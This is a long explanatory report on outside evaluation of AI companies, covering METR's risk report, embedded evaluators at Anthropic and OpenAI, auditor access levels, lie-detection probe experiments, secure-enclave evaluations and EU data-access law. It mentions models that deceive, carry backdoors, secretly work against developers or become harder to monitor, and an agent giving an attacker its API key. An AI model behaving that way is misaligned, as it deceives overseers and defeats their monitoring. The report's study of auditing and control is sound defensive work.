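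In these reviews, an assessor reads a company's confidential information and publishes a conclusion but not all the facts behind it, so readers have to take some of the reasoning on trust. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls this method "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism.

An assessor without confidential access can judge a company only on what it has made public. Giving low scores for missing information encourages openness, but the company can then tell its staff that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. Shlegeris recalls that the AI Lab Watch project marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

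### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR unpublished evidence about how they controlled their agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve the release of its non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, but any of them could withdraw without METR announcing it.

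The option to leave quietly makes the report harder to interpret. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four fairly careful companies and never learned about the others. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the option may have helped persuade four competitors to take part in a pilot. But companies are most likely to leave when their results are bad, which is when the public most needs to see them.

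METR also deliberately made the companies hard to compare by not saying which company some of the evidence came from. Shlegeris argues that easy comparisons pressure companies to behave better but make them less willing to share secrets. The report did include a redaction statement like the one METR later used for the Hugging Face investigation.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

From July 21 to August 11, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood test its system for monitoring AI agents. They could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to Reuters.

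The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently tell readers about any redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep most of the report private, because a full account of how to get around a monitoring system would help an attacker. It is less clear why readers should not know whether OpenAI cut something from the summary. The Hugging Face investigators, who were at OpenAI during some of the same weeks, could disclose this.

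### The dispute over publication

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" the same day. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the contract negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals.

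Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

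OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But it had required approval of METR's June summary, and the summer pilot's terms did not let the researchers disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its policy since then, but evaluators had good reason to want the new terms in writing. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

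The dispute is difficult because evaluators sometimes can't report a finding without revealing a company secret. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model learned to deceive people because its training rewarded a particular kind of answer. The training method may be valuable to competitors, but the evaluator can't explain the problem or show whether the company has fixed it without describing that method.

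In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out the minimum conditions for their work. They asked for control of their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

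### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters describes three tiers of access, which the company was still developing.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Who decides on publication | Evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrow topic | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge | None named |
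| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. A trial period makes some sense, since a new evaluator might mishandle dangerous information. But an evaluator that hopes for these privileges has a reason to soften its criticism of the company that grants them.

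METR's team faces far fewer limits. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team still can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

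Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can complain publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

This right gives METR some leverage, but no judge or agency will rule on the disagreement, so readers have to guess which side is right. The threat of a complaint works best against a company that cares about its reputation for safety, as Anthropic does.

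*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fees and refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, though it uses the companies' free computing credits.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator fits this description less well. In September the company chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

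Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a critical report could still put a profitable relationship at risk.

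### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to the incident.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to go ahead with embedded assessors.

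The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was fired over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

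Later reporting added a possible explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI had been investigating a leak about a feature of its Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI's security staff reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that they had set some messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to disappear. The researchers deny leaking the information.

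Outsiders cannot judge who is right because OpenAI has not published the details. The International Trade Commission's anonymous breach summaries show trade lawyers which mistakes to avoid, but OpenAI's employees cannot learn much from a reference to sensitive information and a breach of trust.

This matters for evaluators because they rely on employees to explain records and point out what is missing. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with outside auditors. OpenAI did sign agreements with outside assessors, including METR, but these do little to address Wang's other worry, that employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

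### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four groups has its own task and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
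| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research negotiated unusually detailed publication rights. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal.

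Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that managers had ignored a failed safety test. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The condition protects OpenAI from one employee's misunderstanding, but a request for confirmation may reveal to a manager that an employee told Apollo about the problem.

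OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team (Mother Jones).

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Court-ordered discovery usually covers such messages because people often tell colleagues things they would leave out of a formal report. For example, Slack messages could show that the team argued for a week about whether a test worked, when OpenAI's safety documents show only that the model passed it.

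Critics concluded that Altman had not kept his promise of employee-like access. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. The company replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The assessments could still find important problems. METR's assessment covers the training run where OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed misbehavior, and the Hugging Face investigators could not examine the role of training. OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, and a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as thezvi points out. Anthropic,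 by contrast, described verifying its safety commitments as part of an embedded evaluator's job.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as a check on the company.

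### How evaluators keep secrets

Evaluators with more access could leak more. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR, and labels its documents and chat channels by level. When a company lets METR test an unreleased model, the model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR says only the researchers on that project can see the model's answers.

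New METR staff practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy warns against revealing secrets in the names of calendar events, which may appear on a screen outside a meeting room. It also warns against betting on public prediction markets about companies METR works with. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone could use a series of such denials to work out which models it can access.

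Some of these rules also limit criticism. Under them, METR's staff should base their comments about AI companies only on public information and, outside official communications, avoid sweeping statements about what one company can't do. These limits are sensible for people who know several companies' secrets. But they mean METR has to share most of what it learns through its official reports, so the companies' power to redact those reports matters more.

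METR had two security problems in 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that switched off the login check. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, which gives software access to a model, and the agent provided it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that the attacker had used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments use so much computing. The key worked only on publicly available models.

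In May, attackers repeatedly probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its website. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had included output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

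The database mistake resembles the clerical errors behind most protective order breaches in trade cases. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. METR showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes at their request.

Evaluators who work inside a company on its own computers avoid some of these risks, because the data don't have to pass through METR's systems. But they can still remember what they see, so Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, similar to those in clean-team contracts.

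Reuters reported that the companies also discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could stop someone from photographing a screen, but would also learn which records the evaluators found suspicious. Employees might also be less frank with evaluators when an observer is in the room.

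It is reasonable to ban individual evaluators from serving two companies. If the ban applied to whole organizations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could easily produce another report covering several companies. Even a ban on individuals would strain METR's staffing. Its website lists 27 technical staff apart from its leadership, so putting teams of six into four companies would leave three people for everything else.

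### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so examiners work on site to catch dangerous decisions early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, Clubic reports.

The biggest difference is legal power. American bank examiners can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a risky practice or remove its managers. The bank can't withhold a category of documents because it fears a leak, or choose more lenient examiners the next year. METR can ask Anthropic for a record and publish the fact if Anthropic refuses, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model that METR considers unsafe.

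Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, also objected to the size of the team. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and would treat their findings as pilot results. That seems right for an overall verdict on the company, but a small team can still do a good job on one well-defined question, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

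METR's position is better for the public in one respect, because METR can publish findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Federal Reserve examiners had flagged serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but depositors did not know about them. However, METR has no regulator to report to, so publication is its main way of influencing a company. A bank examiner who loses an argument over disclosure can still tell a regulator with the power to act, but if METR's most important finding is redacted, Anthropic can be the only party outside METR that knows about it.

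### What METR has published since

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the company announced the new terms. The October 20 review covered the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. The November 5 review returned to the risks from automated AI research, according to METR's *Updates*. Both follow the older approach, in which Anthropic makes an argument and METR checks it.

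*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR lists on its front page, goes further because METR assessed for itself how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what evidence the public needs on three topics: this one, how models misbehave, and whether a company could catch them.

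An evaluator who starts with a question can look for evidence that a company left out of its report, while someone who only reviews the report is likely to miss problems the company never thought to discuss. NPR said in November that a recent report, apparently METR's, on Anthropic's use of AI to develop models much faster had alarmed people in the field. They worried about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help.

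## How much an AI auditor needs to see

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have different tasks and different kinds of access. How much an auditor needs to see depends on the question the audit is trying to answer, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model passes text through a series of layers and produces a probability for every word that could come next. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that the layers use in their calculations. Activations are the temporary results the layers compute while the model handles a particular prompt.

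An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read the replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts access as black-box if the company switches off its safety filters or shows the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities or some activations, and may let the auditor train the model further on chosen examples. With white-box access, the auditor can read and change all the activations and use gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the result.

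Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An auditor who asks 10,000 times and reads the replies has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. If the auditor can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

But even white-box access reveals little about how a company behaves. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in June and advised letting the test continue. An auditor couldn't learn that from the model's weights and would need the security logs or a conversation with the staff.

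Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish access to a model from information about it and the time allowed to test it. Their three access levels combine all of these.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Outline of training topics, standing instructions, summary of internal tests, details of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
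| AL2 | Grey-box, including word probabilities and further training | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full test reports, a breakdown of the training data and internal access rules | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on their reading of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Some evaluators have had less access than the lowest level. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

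More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. An auditor who is short of time can get a precise estimate from fewer prompts by reading the model's word probabilities. But documents won't help a black-box tester much in finding a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. The tester would have to guess the trigger, and might well fail even with the full training data.

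### The argument for deep access

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the minimum for a useful audit, since it provides direct evidence about the system with fewer risks than deeper access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluators need more, because black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

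A 2025 experiment supports deeper access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts did not. The experiment involved only one model and a handful of teams, and we can't tell whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the winners had both.

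*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from models to whole companies. An auditor who tests one model can easily draw the wrong conclusion about its developer. The company may change a filter the following week, run a more dangerous model internally, or protect its public product well while leaving the weights easy to steal. Auditors therefore need incident reports, meeting notes, records of how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. If a company refuses access without good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

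They also describe what audits of different sizes can find. An audit lasting a few weeks or months, mostly through black-box access, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they largely have to take the company's word for everything else. For $1 million or more, they could spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's own tests. They would have a good chance of catching sloppy work or cherry-picked results, but they could still miss a secret training run.

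Ruling out deliberate deception would take continuous monitoring and cost several million dollars a year. The authors did not think this was feasible in January 2026 and recommended the million-dollar version as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would carry out these audits, so they have an interest in demand for such audits.

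### The companies' objections

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned. An auditor who trains a model further, or studies its safety filters, also learns how to get around its safeguards, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

Audits also take staff time and can delay a release. If a company keeps improving a model during a 20-day test, the evaluators may report on a version that nobody will use.

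Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. For example, evaluators can study activations through software that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or work on its premises. These measures protect fairly well against theft of the weights, but evaluators may still take what they remember to a rival. Black-box access isn't completely safe either, since people have used ordinary paid access to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations of a model.

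The objection is much weaker for some documents. A record of a missed security alert might embarrass a company, but it would hardly help a rival build a better model. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to keep such a record from an auditor who has signed an NDA.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's depth of access to the model, the number of queries it could use and its size.

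Each probe started with only the model's final answer. The researchers then added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers one at a time, from the output back toward the input. They ran every combination 64 times.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
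| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | The hidden layer nearest the output |

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections. The fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15.

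More queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. With four queries, an auditor sees two decisions per group and can hardly tell a gap of 0.15 from none, however many hidden layers they can see.

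In the second task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose inputs that reversed the model's decision but were hard to tell from the real inputs. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

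Probes that saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Also seeing the raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Probes with all of this access averaged about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. For probes that saw more than the decisions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

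If the product is public, an auditor can guard against swapped answers more simply by testing it through an ordinary customer account. That won't work for a model the company hasn't released.

The lie detection task used four openly available language models, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

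Here the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations, using a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied between models. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma, where probes that read only the replies scored 0.91, and 0.21 on Mistral, where they scored 0.78.

Goyal and colleagues drew these trade-offs as curves on a chart, with the number of conversations along the bottom and the depth of access up the side. Each curve joins the points where the probe does equally well. A probe given 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while a probe given 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Those two points lie close to the same curve, so an auditor who can't see the hidden layer could ask for thirty times as many conversations and do nearly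 as well.

Extra queries can't always make up for less access. A probe with both the hidden layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98, and on average no method the researchers tried without hidden layers came close. In the swapped-answer task, extra queries don't help at all if the auditor sees only the decisions.

### What the experiments leave open

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included a model denying that it knew the answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, and a model giving one answer in neutral conditions and another under pressure. On the second kind, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made the detectors worse on new lies, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned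 the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

The easiest way for an auditor to collect thousands of known lies is to tell a model to lie, but a detector trained on those lies may miss the ones a model tells without instructions.

The other two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so their figures shouldn't be applied to a large language model. The swapped-answer task also assumed that the developer would pass on genuine activations from the other input, but a developer more determined to cheat might alter the activations too.

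A trained probe is also a limited stand-in for an auditor. It can't follow up an odd result with different questions, and a better method might get more out of the same access. On the other hand, the curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would if, like an auditor, they had only one attempt. The experiments also gave the probes no documents, logs, training data or interviews, so they don't show whether an auditor with black-box access and a full set of incident reports would do better than one with white-box access and no documents. In the reanalysis of drug trials, summary reports contained most of what outsiders needed, but AI companies' documents may be less complete.

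Even so, the results are useful in negotiations. An auditor measuring discrimination in a model's decisions should probably focus on getting a generous number of queries. If the goal is to catch deception, access to one hidden layer may help a great deal, and the company may not have to reveal the rest.

### How a secure enclave keeps both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions in advance, they may end up in its model's training data, and the model's score will then overstate its ability or safety. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company would have to hand over the model's weights.

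A secure enclave is meant to spare both sides that choice. It is hardware that runs agreed code on data that neither the machine's operator nor the other party can read. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside organizations, AVERI (a nonprofit research institute where Brundage works) and Singapore's AI safety institute, had used one to test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model.

1. One side rents the machine, which in this pilot was a Google Cloud server with an Nvidia H100 chip. The side that starts the machine can also switch it off, but has no other special powers.
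2. As the machine starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each layer of its software. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. Changing a single line of code would change the fingerprint.
4. The company uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its prompts, both through encrypted connections. Each side also uploads the code it wants to run.
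5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down. The key that encrypted its memory disappears.

AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies. Singapore's institute used its own unreleased prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

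OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for exchanging and approving the code, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an earlier version of the software, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The Gemini pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material at risk.

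### What the hardware proves

The signed fingerprints show that a genuine chip is running particular software. The encryption stops the machine's operator from reading the data that software is processing. On an ordinary server, the weights, prompts and replies are unencrypted in memory, where the operator can read them. This protection used to slow the work down, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 percent.

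Both sides still have to trust the companies that make the chips, whose lowest layers of software are secret. The guarantees would fail if a manufacturer's keys leaked or if the manufacturer conspired with the cloud provider. In the Gemini pilot, the cloud provider was also the company under test, so it was harder to assume, as most customers reasonably can, that the provider had no motive to conspire.

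The pilot relied on Google in other ways. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, because part of it was proprietary and rewriting that part with open functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the machine was running. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its published code to check that the fingerprint matched.

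*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true of the pilot, but for now it depends partly on Google's good faith. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with an independent group checking the fingerprints, would make the claim much stronger.

The fingerprints also cover the software but not the weights, so they can't show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. An evaluator could look for differences by sending non-secret prompts to both models.

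### Why enclaves suit fixed tests

An enclave works well when the evaluator knows in advance what to ask. The same secret prompts can test each new model, including those of competing companies, without any of the companies seeing them. But both sides have to approve the code before it runs, so following up on a surprising answer may require another round of review. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were already a bigger obstacle than computing power. The largest models would also need many connected enclaves, which the pilot did not attempt.

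The Hugging Face investigators could not have done their work through an enclave, because what they found on one visit shaped what they asked for on the next. An enclave can analyze only the data someone puts into it, and a person would still have to ask an engineer why a record is missing.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an enclave that would let evaluators study a model's internal calculations without seeing its raw weights. The enclave would limit how much information could leave, so that nobody could slowly copy the model. The necessary chips exist, but the part that would give evaluators measurements of the internal calculations is still a design.

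An enclave could also take over some of an embedded evaluator's routine work. The evaluator would read the company's documents, talk to its staff and work out which tests matter. The enclave could then repeat those tests on every new model, including those developed after the evaluator has left.

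## Laws that could open AI companies' evaluations to outsiders

AVERI was able to test Gemini in a secure enclave because Google agreed, and METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. A law could give outsiders access that a company can't simply refuse. In October 2025 the European Union began letting researchers apply for internal data from social networks and search engines, and the same rules will cover ChatGPT from January 2027. The laws and bills written for AI companies mostly give access to officials or auditors, so a company's critics depend on what those officials and auditors publish.

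### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern what the law calls systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to elections, children or public health.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, rather than to the company. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's. *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests. They must also disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of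 charge.

Unlike American trade lawyers and most others given confidential access, vetted researchers under Article 40 must report their findings, while protecting users' personal data.

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the company a request that sets the date and method of access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets the coordinator have the company either send the data to the researchers or keep the data in a secure system similar to a data room. The system's operator must log the researchers' activity and give them enough computing power for the project. The regulation also states that companies should not restrict the researchers' choice of software. These rules would have made work much easier for the Study 329 team, who could view only one page at a time through GSK's portal.

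The regulation lists the results of pre-release tests on new features as an example of data that researchers can request. A company therefore can't withhold its tests just because they are internal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to see an AI company's safety evaluations.

### When a company objects

A company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a request. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another means of access, or other data, that would serve the researchers' purpose.

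The coordinator then has 15 days to rule. For a trade-secret objection, it considers how well the company has supported its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the access terms would reduce that harm. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) says that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, such as by adding security requirements, but not an automatic reason to refuse access.

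Researchers still have to show that they need the data. But unlike the phone company in *Qwest*, a company that objects under Article 40 has to suggest an alternative. This is fairer because the company knows what its data contain.

A company whose objection fails can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the coordinator may decline. It can also go to court. If every step takes the maximum time and nobody sues, a researcher could wait about 33 weeks: 16 for the application, four for the objection and 13 for the mediation. The coordinator can extend the 16 weeks. Such a wait may be tolerable for a study of elections, but an AI company could replace a model several times while a researcher waits for its test results.

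### What researchers have got so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had not approved any, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, that Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

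In the one conflicting account, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in early September that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request, made in the week the rules took effect. Weller's talk came after the article, so AlgorithmWatch probably did not have the data yet.

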